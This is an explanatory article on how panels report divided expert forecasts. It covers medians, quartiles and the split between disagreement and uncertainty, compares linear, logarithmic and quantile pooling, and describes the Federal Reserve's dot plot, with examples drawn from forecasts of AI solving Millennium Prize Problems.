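# Reporting divided expert forecasts: medians, minority views and split panels

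## What a divided panel is and how its forecast becomes one number

Governments, central banks and scientific bodies often ask several people to forecast the same thing, such as next year's inflation, the warming from a given level of emissions, or the year a technology will arrive. The people who answer form a panel, whether they sit on a committee, fill in a survey or use a forecasting website. They seldom agree, so whoever publishes the result has to decide how much of the disagreement to report. The usual choice is the median, the middle value when the answers are sorted.

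The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a recent example of a divided panel. In 2025 it asked experts how likely AI is to solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven of these problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each. Mathematicians had solved one by the time of the survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance. But a quarter of the experts gave more than about 81%, and another quarter gave less than about 30%. The top tenth gave 95% or higher. The bottom tenth gave 15% or lower according to the paper, but 10% or lower according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the web report on the same round of 277 experts.

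Experts with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Experts with low forecasts mostly passed over the remark or dismissed it as company talk. The two groups also read the question differently. Some counted any real speed-up of human work as substantial assistance, while others counted only work that mathematicians could not have done without AI. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster (someone selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments), started from the prize's rules, which require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. He put the chance at 2% by 2027 and 80% by 2040 in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He also warned that a loosely worded question can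 lead to "100 people forecasting 100 different questions".

In September 2026 the AI company OpenAI announced, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), that one of its systems had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of another Millennium Prize problem, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had developed with the company's model Claude. A day later the communities around Lean, a programming language for checking proofs, certified it in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). These events don't settle LEAP's question by themselves, because LEAP requires credible reports from the Clay Institute that a solution exists, and a majority of five specialists must agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably not achievable without it. In December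 the institute had still not decided whether to award the prize, according to the International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026). A low answer in 2025 may therefore have come from doubt about AI or from doubt about how quickly a prize committee works, and a reader who sees only "60%" cannot tell how much each contributed.

### The basic terms

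If five forecasters give an event 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 95%, the median, or middle answer, is 30%. With an even number of forecasters, the median is the midpoint of the two middle answers. The mean, which is the sum of the answers divided by their number, is 41%. A quarter of the answers lie at or below the lower quartile, and a quarter lie at or above the upper quartile. On the Millennium question the quartiles are roughly 30% and 81%, so the middle half of the panel ranges from "probably not" to "very likely".

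Medians and quartiles of this kind describe a group of people. A probability distribution describes a belief about a quantity that could take many values, such as a date, by spreading 100% of the probability across them. The belief can be one person's or the merged beliefs of a panel. A cumulative distribution, or CDF, plots this as a curve showing the probability that the event has happened by each date, so the curve never falls.

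Metaculus, a public forecasting website, combines individual forecasts into one curve in *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024). The question is when an AI working on its own will settle a Millennium Prize Problem and have the result published in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. In one snapshot, with 17 forecasters, the combined curve put the probability at 26.5% by the start of 2030, 50% by December 2035, 75% by August 2045 and 92.7% by January 2070. The median date is the point where the curve crosses 50%, here December 2035. This means the combined forecast gave an even chance that the event comes before that date and an even chance that it comes later, including a 7.3% chance that it comes after January 2070. Readers often mistake the median date for the year in which the forecasters expect the event.

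The word "median" has two uses, and LEAP often uses both at once. An expert forecasting the share of working hours in which people will use AI, for example, gives her own median, the value she thinks the true share is equally likely to be above or below. LEAP then publishes the median of all the experts' medians.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 60% of the events she gives a 60% chance will happen. Checking this takes many forecasts. Even if LEAP eventually counts the Riemann proof as a "yes", that one event cannot show that the experts who gave it 81% were better calibrated than those who gave it 30%, because both groups thought it could happen.

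### Disagreement and uncertainty

Disagreement is the spread between different members' forecasts, while uncertainty is the spread within one member's distribution. A published median shows neither, and panels with very different amounts of each can have the same median.

Suppose ten people forecast when a technology will arrive. On one panel, all ten give 2040 as their median and say that 2030 or 2060 would not much surprise them. On another, five are almost sure of 2030 and five are almost sure of 2050. The panel median is 2040 in both cases. Nobody on the first panel knows when the technology will arrive, and more discussion will probably not narrow their range. On the second panel, at least five members are badly wrong, and none expects the technology in 2040. It is worth asking the second panel what each camp predicts for the next two or three years, because some early observation ought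 to favor one camp over the other.

For a yes-or-no event, the panel's total variance (the standard measure of spread) is exactly the sum of two parts, uncertainty and disagreement. The event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, so a member who gives it probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. Uncertainty is the average of these individual variances, and disagreement is the variance of the members' probabilities around their mean. If everyone says 50%, the total is 0.25, all of it from uncertainty. If half the members say 5% and half say 95%, the total is still 0.25, but uncertainty accounts for only 0.0475 and disagreement for the other 0.2025, or 81%.

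Murphy and colleagues made the same kind of division for the LEAP questions on which experts could state a range. Disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation, and each expert's own uncertainty for 49%. The calculation excludes the Millennium question because each expert gave only one probability per date. It includes a question about what share of the sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 will come from drugs that AI discovered. The median expert said 25%. The experts' central answers had quartiles of 10% and 50%, while a typical expert's own range ran from 10% to 43%.

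That balance depends on the panel as well as the subject. In forecasts of the share of US ride-hailing trips that self-driving cars will provide in 2030, disagreement made up 47% of the variation among experts but 66% among members of the public. These percentages depend somewhat on method, because LEAP has only three points from each person (the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles) and fits a smooth curve through them before pooling. Differences in how people understood the question also count as disagreement.

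### Minority scenarios and tail risks

A low average probability can arise in two ways. Suppose every member of a ten-person panel gives an event a 5% chance. The event is then a tail risk, an outcome that most members think unlikely but possible. If one member instead gives it 50% and the other nine give it 0%, the average is still 5%, but the event is a minority scenario, which a few members take seriously and most do not.

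The average is sometimes enough. A planner who trusts the ten members equally and must decide today how much to spend on protection faces the same expected loss whether all ten say 5% or one says 50% and the rest say zero. A planner with time to investigate should treat the two panels differently. If everyone says 5%, the members have no disagreement to settle, and the open question is whether a 5% chance justifies the cost of precautions. If one member says 50%, the planner should find out why. That member may have seen a result the others missed or misread the question, or may have poor judgment. A few hours of questioning could move the right figure most of the way to 50% or to zero, so questioning is far more valuable here than on a panel that already agrees. The planner can also ask the other nine how they arrived at zero, since a forecast of zero treats the event as impossible.

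The median differs between the two cases, but in an unhelpful direction, since it is 5% for the panel that agrees and 0% for the panel with the lone dissenter. A milder version occurred on Metaculus, where *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, by clearthis and Caracoa, asked about a solution before July 2025. Among 73 forecasters, the median was 1.0% and the mean 2.8%. If all answers count equally, three people at 45% and seventy at 1% would produce that gap, but so would thirty-three at 5% and forty at 1%. The first pattern is a minority scenario and the second is close to a shared tail risk, and a reader cannot tell from the median and mean which it was.

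LEAP's shorter-range answers show a clearer minority view. The median expert gave a 10% chance of AI solving or substantially helping with a Millennium problem by the end of 2027, and the upper quartile was only 20%, but the highest tenth of forecasts were 44.5% or above. Someone who read only the median in November 2025 would have missed this group and had little reason to plan for the announcements of the following autumn.

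### What a panel can publish

There are six common forms of publication, and a panel can combine them. The table applies each to the two ten-member panels above.

| Form | What it shows | All ten members at 5% | Nine at 0%, one at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median alone | The middle answer | 5% | 0% |
| Median with a range | The middle answer and the span of, usually, the middle half of the panel | 5%, range 5% to 5% | 0%, range 0% to 0% |
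| All individual answers | Every member's number, with any clusters and gaps | Ten marks at 5% | Nine marks at 0%, one at 50% |
| Pooled distribution | One merged set of probabilities, most simply the average of the members' own | 5% | 5% |
| Scenarios | What the possible futures look like and what each depends on | The event as an unlikely turn that all members allow for | The event as a future that one member takes seriously |
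| Signed dissent | Who rejects the panel's forecast, and for what reasons | Nothing to sign | A forecast of 0% and one member's statement in favour of 50% |

The range in the second row is the most likely to mislead, because it looks like a full account of the disagreement. A range between quartiles leaves out a quarter of the panel at each end, and on a small panel that can be everyone who holds an unusual view. Printing the top and bottom tenths as well, as LEAP does, includes some of those people. A pooled distribution counts the minority's probability in the total but doesn't show that a minority supplied it. Individual answers show everything except the reasons, which require scenarios or a written dissent.

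### Why the median is the usual choice

The median leaves out a lot, but it resists extreme answers. In the five-person example above, the forecaster at 95% could move to 40% and the median would stay at 30%, while the mean would fall from 41% to 30%. A typing error or a careless response therefore does little damage. A member also gains little by exaggerating to pull the result upward, because once his forecast is above the median, raising it further changes nothing.

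The median is also simple, and it counts every member once, so the organiser need not rank the experts or throw out answers that look foolish. A plain mean is equally neutral in principle, but a few wild answers can move it so far that the organiser feels pressure to delete them, which would mean judging the experts. The median is also easier to use for dates, because it needs only the order of the answers, and "never" can be placed last. The 17 Metaculus forecasters put 7.3% on some time after January 2070, and no one can compute a mean date from that without deciding how long after, or what number to use for "never".

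Taking the median fails on some questions. If three members divide their probability among three scenarios as 80/10/10, 10/80/10 and 10/10/80, the median for every scenario is 10%, and the published forecast adds up to 30%. Murphy and colleagues used averages for this reason when they asked experts to predict what share of the panel would choose slow, moderate or rapid AI progress as the best description of events at the end of 2030. The average prediction for "rapid" was 23% of panelists, and the median was 20%.

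The median resists extreme answers, but when a panel is split almost evenly, replacing one member can move it a long way. Suppose five members forecast 2030 and six forecast 2050, so the median is 2050. If one of the six resigns and her replacement forecasts 2030, the median falls by twenty years to 2030, although none of the ten remaining members has changed their mind. The mean falls by less than two years, from late 2040 to early 2039.

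## The mathematics of combining forecasts that disagree

The median's tendency to jump is part of a wider problem with combining forecasts. When panel members give whole probability distributions rather than single numbers, the organiser has to merge them, and the standard methods can produce very different forecasts from the same beliefs.

These methods can give very different probabilities from the same forecasts. Suppose ten people forecast the year in which a technology will arrive. Six of them, the late camp, hold a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 2060 with a standard deviation of 8 years. The other four, the early camp, hold one centred on 2032 with a standard deviation of 3 years. The probability that the technology arrives by 2040 is 0.6% using the pointwise median, 7% using quantile averaging, 40% using the linear pool and 77% using the logarithmic pool.

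All four methods start from the same ten opinions. For the six members of the late camp, 2040 is 20 years before the centre of the forecast, or 2.5 standard deviations, so a normal distribution puts 0.62% of the probability before 2040. For the four members of the early camp, 2040 is 8 years after the centre, or 2.67 standard deviations, so 99.62% of the probability falls before 2040.

### Four methods and four answers

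Write F₁(t), …, Fₙ(t) for the members' cumulative curves, so that Fᵢ(t) is the probability member i gives to arrival by date t. The pointwise median takes the middle value at each date:

F(t) = median of F₁(t), …, Fₙ(t)

For 2040, the sorted answers are six of 0.62% followed by four of 99.62%. The fifth and sixth are both 0.62%, so that is the median. The late camp also supplies the two middle values at every other date, so the merged curve is identical to the late camp's own, and the organiser would have published the same forecast if the early camp had never replied.

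The linear pool is the plain average of the probabilities at each date:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

Here that is 0.6 × 0.62% + 0.4 × 99.62%, or 40.2%. The pooled distribution has two humps, one for each camp, with very little probability between them. It describes the beliefs of someone who thinks one of the ten is right and has no idea which.

Quantile averaging works sideways. For each probability level p, the organiser finds the date at which each member's curve reaches p, written Qᵢ(p), and averages the dates:

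Q(p) = [Q₁(p) + … + Qₙ(p)] / n

*Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (Taylor and Meng, 2023) calls the linear pool vertical averaging and this method horizontal averaging, after the direction in which each averages the curves on a graph. When every member's distribution is normal, the horizontal average is also normal. Its centre is the average of the centres, 0.6 × 2060 + 0.4 × 2032 = 2048.8, and its standard deviation is the average of the standard deviations, 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6. The year 2040 is 1.47 standard deviations below the centre, which gives a 7.1% probability of a date in or before 2040.

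The logarithmic pool multiplies. It uses the densities fᵢ(t), the heights of the members' bell curves, and takes their geometric mean:

f(t) = c × [f₁(t) × … × fₙ(t)]^(1/n)

The constant c rescales the result so that it adds up to 100%. With normal distributions the result is also normal, but each member now counts in proportion to precision, which is one divided by the variance. An early-camp member has a precision of 1/9 and a late-camp member 1/64. Multiplying these by the camps' shares of the panel gives weights of 0.0444 for the early camp and 0.0094 for the late one, which sum to 0.0538. The pooled centre is the weighted average of 2032 and 2060, about 2036.9, and the pooled standard deviation is √(1/0.0538), about 4.3 years. 2040 is therefore 0.72 standard deviations above the centre, and the probability of a date by 2040 is 77%.

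| Method | Arrival by 2040 | Arrival between 2040 and 2050 | Median date | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise median | 0.6% | 10% | 2060 | 8.0 years |
| Quantile averaging | 7% | 51% | 2049 | 6.0 years |
| Linear pool | 40% | 6% | 2052 | 15.2 years |
| Logarithmic pool | 77% | 23% | 2037 | 4.3 years |

In the column for 2040 to 2050, quantile averaging gives a 51% chance, although no member gives that decade more than 10%. This happens because averaging dates from two distant camps produces dates in the gap between them.

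The logarithmic pool is close to the early camp's forecast, even though that camp is smaller, because its members are much more certain. The pool multiplies members' densities, so a near-zero density from a few members can outweigh a mild preference from many. An early-camp member's density is about 8 billion billion times lower at 2060 than at 2032, while a late-camp member's is only about 460 times lower at 2032 than at 2060.

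The logarithmic pool is strongly influenced by probabilities near zero, and sometimes it should be. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, imagines a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert has checked the first bed and gives it a 0.04% chance, another has checked the second and gives it the same chance, and each splits the remaining probability evenly between the other two beds. The linear pool gives the third bed about 50%, while the logarithmic pool gives it 94.6%. The logarithmic result is far more sensible because each expert had good reason to nearly rule out the bed they had checked.

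Forecasters of distant technology seldom have such grounds. When someone reports only a central date and a rough range, odds of billions of billions to one come from the organiser's assumption of a bell curve, not from anything the forecaster meant to say. If each early-camp member instead sets aside a 5% probability for being completely wrong and spreads it evenly over 2025 to 2125, the logarithmic pool's answer for 2040 falls from 77% to about 13%, while the linear pool's falls from 40% to 39%. A planner should be wary of a figure that depends so heavily on tail probabilities nobody thought about.

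The logarithmic answer also depends on how finely the organiser divides the outcomes. If the only question is whether the technology arrives by 2040, yes or no, the logarithmic pool becomes the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the probability divided by its complement:

odds = (odds₁ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

The late camp's odds are 0.00625 and the early camp's are about 260. The geometric mean is 0.00625^0.6 × 260^0.4, or 0.44, which corresponds to a probability of 31%. The members' beliefs and the organiser's method are the same as before, but the answer is 31% instead of 77% because the yes/no question leaves out which years each camp rules out. The linear pool gives 40% either way. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) reports that earlier theorists proved that, with three or more outcomes, linear pooling is the only method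 that gives a unanimous panel its own forecast back and bases the answer about an event solely on the members' probabilities for that event.

The logarithmic pool has a different advantage, which theorists call external Bayesianity. If everyone interprets new evidence the same way, pooling before updating gives the same result as updating before pooling. The linear pool lacks this property. Suppose 2040 passes and the technology has not arrived. A planner who updates the linear pool will cut the early camp's share from 40% to about 0.3%, because that camp gave this outcome a probability of only 0.4%. If an organiser instead asks all ten members to update their own forecasts and then averages them again, the early camp will still have a 40% share. Repeated polling with equal weights therefore discards each camp's record every time.

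### When one member changes camp

Suppose now that members of the late camp defect, one at a time, and adopt the early camp's distribution.

| Late–early split | Median of the members' dates | By 2040: pointwise median | By 2040: quantile averaging | By 2040: linear pool | By 2040: logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–4 | 2060 | 0.6% | 7% | 40% | 77% |
| 5–5 | 2046 | 50% | 14% | 50% | 87% |
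| 4–6 | 2032 | 99.6% | 26% | 60% | 93% |

When two members switch sides, the median date moves by 28 years and the median probability goes from near-impossible to near-certain. The linear pool moves by ten percentage points for each member who switches, which is one member's share of the panel. The median is hard to defend, at least on a panel split this evenly, because one swing voter counts for almost everything while the eighth and ninth most similar opinions count for nothing. It works well on a panel with one central cluster, because the members near the middle mostly agree and swapping one for another changes little.

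According to Taylor and Meng, Hora and colleagues showed in 2013 that the pointwise median gives the same curve whether it is taken over probabilities or dates. An exact tie, as in the 5–5 row, is an exception if the organiser uses the midpoint of the two middle values. The midpoint of the dates 2032 and 2060 is 2046, but the midpoint of the two camps' probabilities reaches 50% just before 2040.

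The jumps remain after linear pooling if the organiser publishes only the pooled median date. That date goes from 2052 to 2040 to 2035 as the two members switch sides, because the pooled curve is almost flat where it crosses 50%. The pooled mean moves less, from 2048.8 to 2046 to 2043.2. Any single date is a poor summary of a two-humped distribution, and the probability of arrival by a stated year is much steadier.

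### Splitting the variance

The linear pool has a standard deviation of 15.2 years, almost twice that of the less certain camp. The extra width comes from disagreement, and the variance shows exactly how much. If member i has mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, and μ is the average of the means, then

pooled variance = average of σᵢ² + average of (μᵢ − μ)²

On the right, the average of σᵢ² measures uncertainty: 0.6 × 64 + 0.4 × 9 = 42. The average of (μᵢ − μ)² measures disagreement. The late camp's mean is 11.2 years above 2048.8 and the early camp's is 16.8 years below it, so the disagreement is 0.6 × 125.4 + 0.4 × 282.2, or about 188. Disagreement makes up 82% of the total of 230. The earlier split for yes-or-no events is the same formula applied to an outcome that can only be 0 or 1.

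Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, shows that the same split holds for a large family of other measures of spread, including ones that compare whole distributions instead of means. He also rewrites disagreement as a sum over pairs of members. The ten-member panel has 45 pairs, 24 of which cross the divide between the camps. Each crossing pair contributes 28² / 100 = 7.84, and 24 × 7.84 gives the same 188. In this form, disagreement measures how far apart two randomly chosen members are, which may be easier to explain than a variance.

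The other methods discard the disagreement. The quantile average has a variance of 36 and the logarithmic pool has a variance of 18.6, both below the members' average variance of 42. A reader who saw either curve would conclude that this panel was fairly sure of the date.

Krüger's analysis also shows what an organiser gains by pooling. The Brier score is a penalty equal to the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). If the technology arrives by 2040, the average member's penalty is 0.593 and the linear pool's is 0.357. If it doesn't, the figures are 0.397 and 0.162. In both cases the pool does better by 0.235, which is the variance of the members' ten probabilities. Publishing the median is riskier, with a penalty of 0.988 if the technology arrives and practically zero if it doesn't. However, the pool is only guaranteed to do better than the average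 member, and whichever camp turns out to be right will have beaten it easily.

Neyman and Roughgarden prove that, under the Brier score, no other single forecast guarantees a larger improvement over the average member than the linear pool does. The logarithmic pool has the same guarantee under the logarithmic score, where the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters a great deal. An organiser choosing between the two pools could therefore start by asking which errors would do the most harm. Someone buying insurance against a rare disaster has reason to care about the difference between 1% and 0.1%, but also has the most to lose if a member carelessly gives a probability near zero.

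### Totals and expected losses

If each member divides 100% among several outcomes, the averages also add up to 100%, because the organiser is only adding the same figures in a different order. The medians may not add up to 100%, because the middle answer for each outcome can come from a different person. The published set may therefore match no member's forecast. Its total can fall short, as in the earlier example of three forecasters whose medians came to 30%, or overshoot. If three people answer 45/45/10, 45/10/45 and 10/45/45, the median for every outcome is 45%, and the total is 135%.

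The problem does not appear in the ten-member panel, because one camp has a majority and supplies the median in every category. It appears once there are three camps, or when members of one camp disagree with each other.

For dates, the organiser can always get probabilities that total 100% by taking the median of the cumulative probabilities and subtracting neighbouring values. This does not work for scenarios without a natural order, because the result depends on the order in which the organiser lists them. The same three forecasters, at 80/10/10, 10/80/10 and 10/10/80, have cumulative figures of 80/90/100, 10/90/100 and 10/20/100. The medians are 10/90/100, and subtraction gives 10/80/10. The scenario listed second gets 80%, even though the three forecasts together favour none of the scenarios.

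Expected losses raise a similar difficulty. Suppose a city will lose $100 million if the technology arrives by 2040 and nothing otherwise. Each late-camp member expects a loss of $0.62 million, and each early-camp member expects a loss of $99.62 million. The average is $40.2 million, and the linear pool's curve gives the same figure, as it would for any other schedule of losses. The pointwise median gives $0.62 million. It would give the same figure if all ten members belonged to the late camp, so the city cannot tell from the median curve whether it faces a small expected loss or one 65 times larger.

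A median date alone is worse still, because expected loss depends on how much probability lies in the costly part of the distribution, and a median marks only the halfway point. Song, Wang and Kong (2026) give an example in *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics*. For a yes/no event coded as 1 or 0, a forecaster who thinks it 60% likely and one who thinks it 90% likely both have a median of 1. If the event would cost $100 million, their expected losses are $60 million and $90 million.

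### Underconfident pools and the proposed remedies

The main theoretical objection to the linear pool is that it tends to be underconfident. In an example from Neyman, a coin has an unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely, and two forecasters each see a different flip before predicting the next one. A forecaster who has seen heads should give heads a probability of 2/3. If both have seen heads, the correct probability is 3/4, but the average of their forecasts is still 2/3. Over many such coins, each forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the pool is underconfident, because the coin comes up heads 75% of the time when the pooled forecast is 67%.

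Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, prove more generally that a linear pool of differing calibrated forecasts is too wide, extending their 2010 finding on yes/no events. Each outcome falls at some percentile of a forecaster's distribution. If the forecaster is calibrated, these percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a variance of 1/12. An outcome's percentile in the linear pool is the average of its percentiles in the members' distributions. Because the members' percentiles are not identical, their average has a variance below 1/12. Outcomes therefore land near the centre of the pooled distribution more often than they would if its width were right. Krüger adds that the excess width grows with the members' disagreement.

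These results depend on the members being calibrated. Gneiting and Ranjan note that in practice individual distributions are often too narrow, and the added width of the pool then makes up for the members' overconfidence. They think this helps explain why linear pools have done so well in applications.

Extremizing is the most direct remedy. The organiser pools the forecasts and then pushes the result away from the starting opinion, or prior, that the members held before seeing their evidence. Let L stand for log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. With L̄ the average of the members' log-odds and L₀ the prior's, the extremized forecast is

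L = L₀ + d × (L̄ − L₀)

With d = 1, this is the geometric mean of odds. Larger values of d move the combined forecast further from the prior. In the coin example, the prior is 50%, so L₀ is zero, and moving from 2/3 to 3/4 requires d to be about 1.6. If both forecasters had watched the same flip, they would share a single piece of evidence, and d should be 1. If the members' evidence is independent given the outcome, d should be n, the number of members. Neyman reports that Satopää and colleagues got good results on real questions with weights equivalent to d = 2.

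For the ten-member panel, the formula's answer depends heavily on the prior. The geometric mean of odds is 31%. With d = 2, extremizing lowers it to 16% if the prior is 50%, but raises it to 64% if the prior is 10%, because 31% is then evidence in favour. Everyone knows the prior in a coin problem, but in a dispute about when a technology will arrive, it may be what the two camps are arguing about. Extremizing suits a panel whose members have separate reasons for leaning the same way, whereas this panel's members lean in opposite directions.

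Quantile averaging avoids the linear pool's excess width. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler argued for it in 2013. As Taylor and Meng summarise their argument, the quantile average has the same mean as the linear pool but always a lower variance, and the linear pool will often be too wide. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) attributes the difference to the members' disagreement about the mean, which widens the linear pool but not the quantile average. If ten economists share a model and their central forecasts for next year's inflation differ by a few tenths of a point, that extra width is mostly noise, and removing it makes sense.

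*Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) finds that the quantile average of two normal distributions with different centres always has a single peak, and that its tails are generally thinner than those of either original. In the ten-member panel, where the camps are 28 years apart, the quantile average gives a 0.3% chance of arrival by 2032, although four of the ten members think arrival by then is as likely as not. Taylor and Meng report that Roger Cooke and colleagues have warned against quantile averaging for this reason, but tests on real forecasts have given mixed results. Krüger proves that if each member's forecasts are strictly calibrated, neither the quantile average nor the linear pool will be. Strict calibration means that whenever a member issues a particular distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution.

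Taylor and Meng propose a compromise, averaging the curves along a slanted line at any angle between horizontal and vertical. The organiser chooses the angle that would have scored best on past forecasts. Gneiting and Ranjan's alternatives, which reshape the linear pool with adjustable parameters, also need a record of outcomes to fit those parameters. A panel that issues weekly or quarterly forecasts soon builds up such a record, but a panel forecasting a technology that will arrive once, decades from now, won't have one to use.

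Song and colleagues ask what an organiser can guarantee with only the members' medians and no track record. They look for the rule with the smallest worst case, measured by how much its squared error could exceed that of an analyst who sees everyone's evidence. With no assumptions, no rule beats ignoring the panel and naming the midpoint of the possible range, because some evidence is informative only when combined. If the outcome depends on whether two coins match, and each person sees one coin, neither can predict the outcome alone, but they could work it out by sharing what they saw.

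The authors then assume diminishing returns, meaning that each further member's evidence adds no more than it would have added to a smaller group. The best rule becomes

forecast = (1/n) × average of the medians + (1 − 1/n) × midpoint of the range

Ten members get a combined weight of one tenth. If the ten-member panel's range of possible dates runs from 2026 to 2126, the midpoint is 2076 and the rule gives about 2073, later than any member's median. If the range ends in 2076, the rule gives 2051. The organiser's choice of range therefore determines nearly the whole answer. Even then, with outcomes scaled from 0 to 1, the rule's worst-case excess error for ten members is 0.2475, only slightly less than the 0.25 from ignoring them.

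This rule is useful for showing how little a median conveys in the worst case, but using it to publish technology forecasts would be a mistake. Intervals can convey just as little. The same paper finds that if members report only an 80% interval, no rule can improve on the midpoint's worst case, even for a panel of two. For ten members, the most useful interval covers only about 17% of each person's probability. These are guarantees against the worst possible pattern of evidence, and a typical panel will be more informative. But an organiser who wants a mean or an expected loss should ask for it, or for the full distribution, rather than reconstructing it from medians.

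### How often calibrated forecasters can clash

The underconfidence result applies to the ten-member panel only if people who say 0.6% and 99.6% about the same event can all be calibrated. *Bounds on the probability of radically different opinions* (Burdzy and Pitman, 2019) studies two "coherent" forecasters, meaning that they start from the same opinion, receive different information and update correctly. It shows that their forecasts can differ by 1 − δ or more on at most a fraction 2δ of occasions. For a gap of 99 percentage points, δ is 0.01, so coherent forecasters can differ this much at most 2% of the time.

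The proof assumes only that Ann and Bob are calibrated. Whenever Ann says 1% or less and Bob says 99% or more, one of them misses, Ann if the event happens and Bob if it doesn't. Because they are calibrated, Ann misses on at most 1% of the occasions when she goes that low, and Bob on at most 1% of those when he goes that high. The same limits apply when the roles are reversed. Neither forecaster can be very low and very high at once, so each misses in this way on at most 1% of all occasions, and the two clash on at most 2%.

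Burdzy and Pal (2019), in *Contradictory Predictions*, found the exact maximum probability that two calibrated forecasters differ by at least 1 − δ, for gaps wider than 50 points. It is 2δ/(1 + δ), and they gave an example that reaches it. For δ = 0.01, suppose there are 101 equally likely cases. In 99 of them the event fails, and both forecasters say 1%. In one of the other two, Ann learns for certain that the event will happen while Bob still says 1%, and in the other, Bob learns it and Ann doesn't. Both are perfectly calibrated, yet they differ by 99 points in 2 cases out of 101. In both of those cases, the forecaster who says 100% is right. Subtracting every probability from 100% gives a mirror-image example in which the forecaster who says 0% is right.

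Large gaps between forecasts can occur more often on larger panels. Cichomski and Osękowski (2022), in *Contradictory predictions with multiple agents*, extend the result to n forecasters. They show that, for any g above one half, the gap between the highest and lowest forecasts can reach g on at most a fraction n(1 − g)/(2 − g) of occasions. For ten forecasters and a gap of 99 percentage points, this limit is about 10%.

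The limits matter only for extreme gaps. The quartiles of LEAP's Millennium question, 30% and 81%, are 51 points apart, and two coherent experts could have a gap that wide on up to 66% of questions. A 50-point gap could occur on every question, since one forecaster may know nothing and say 50% while the other knows the answer. Ordinary expert disagreement, even when it looks dramatic on a chart, is therefore compatible with everyone being calibrated.

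The ten-member panel is much harder to reconcile with that. A single split could be one of the rare permitted clashes. But if the same people split this way on question after question, at least some of them must be badly calibrated, and the theorem that the linear pool is underconfident no longer applies to them. The 40% then reflects the planner's real uncertainty about which camp is wrong, and narrowing the distribution would hide that uncertainty.

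## How central banks publish split projections

Central banks regularly publish forecasts from policymakers who disagree, and investors trade on them within seconds. The US Federal Reserve (Fed) publishes its forecasts, called the Summary of Economic Projections, four times a year. Its rate-setting body, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), has up to 19 participants: the governors in Washington and the presidents of the twelve regional reserve banks. Only 12 vote at any one meeting, but all can contribute forecasts.

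### How the Fed's projections work

Each participant decides which path for interest rates would best serve the Fed's two goals, maximum employment and stable prices. She writes down where the federal funds rate, the overnight rate that the FOMC steers, should be at the end of this year, at the end of each of the next few years, and in the longer run. She then gives the most likely outcomes for growth, unemployment and inflation if the FOMC follows her path. The forecasts of the nineteen participants may therefore each assume a different policy.

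The Fed sorts the answers to each question separately. It publishes the median, the range from lowest to highest, and a "central tendency" that leaves out the three highest and three lowest answers. It also publishes the dot plot, a chart with one unnamed dot for each participant's preferred interest rate.

Each dot shows the interest rate that one participant recommends, so a participant who wants a rate of 3% but expects her colleagues to outvote her still writes down 3%. The Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2025) includes a note that the rate projections are not forecasts of the most likely outcomes. The St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog post *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections, September 2025* (2025) similarly describes the projections as neither a committee plan nor a decision. The dots are anonymous, so readers can't tell which ones belong to participants with a vote.

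Asking participants for the most likely outcome can also hide which way they lean. Suppose a participant sees a 40% chance that the economy will call for steady rates, a 35% chance of one rise and a 25% chance of two. She puts her dot at "no change", although she thinks a rise is more likely than not. If everyone else thought the same, all the dots would sit at "no change" and readers would not see that the whole panel leaned towards a rise. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference* (2026), Kevin Warsh, who became Fed chair that year, said that each of his colleagues' projections was more likely than that person's other scenarios, but not more likely than not.

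The published medians may not form a consistent forecast, since each may come from a different participant. The Fed doesn't show which inflation forecast goes with which interest-rate dot, so a low dot could belong to someone who expects inflation to fall or to someone willing to tolerate higher inflation. Loretta Mester, a former president of the Cleveland Fed, argued for years that the Fed should link each participant's projections.

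The dots also show only how much policymakers disagree. To show uncertainty, the Fed draws a band around the median, based on how far government and private forecasts have missed over the past 20 years. In the Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), the June 2026 dots for the end of 2027 run from 2.9% to 4.4%. The typical past error that far ahead is 1.8 percentage points either way, so the band around the 3.6% median runs from 1.8% to 5.4%. Under the Fed's assumptions, the outcome has about a 70% chance of falling inside such a band. Someone who read the spread of the dots as the range of plausible outcomes would be far too confident.

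### Why the Fed added the dots and then the median

The Fed began publishing its participants' quarterly forecasts of growth, unemployment and inflation in late 2007. It added the dots in January 2012, under Ben Bernanke. Short-term interest rates were then close to zero, so the Fed had little room to cut them and wanted to influence expectations of future rates. According to the FOMC's minutes from the time, the projections were meant to help the public understand the committee's decisions and how they depend on the economic outlook.

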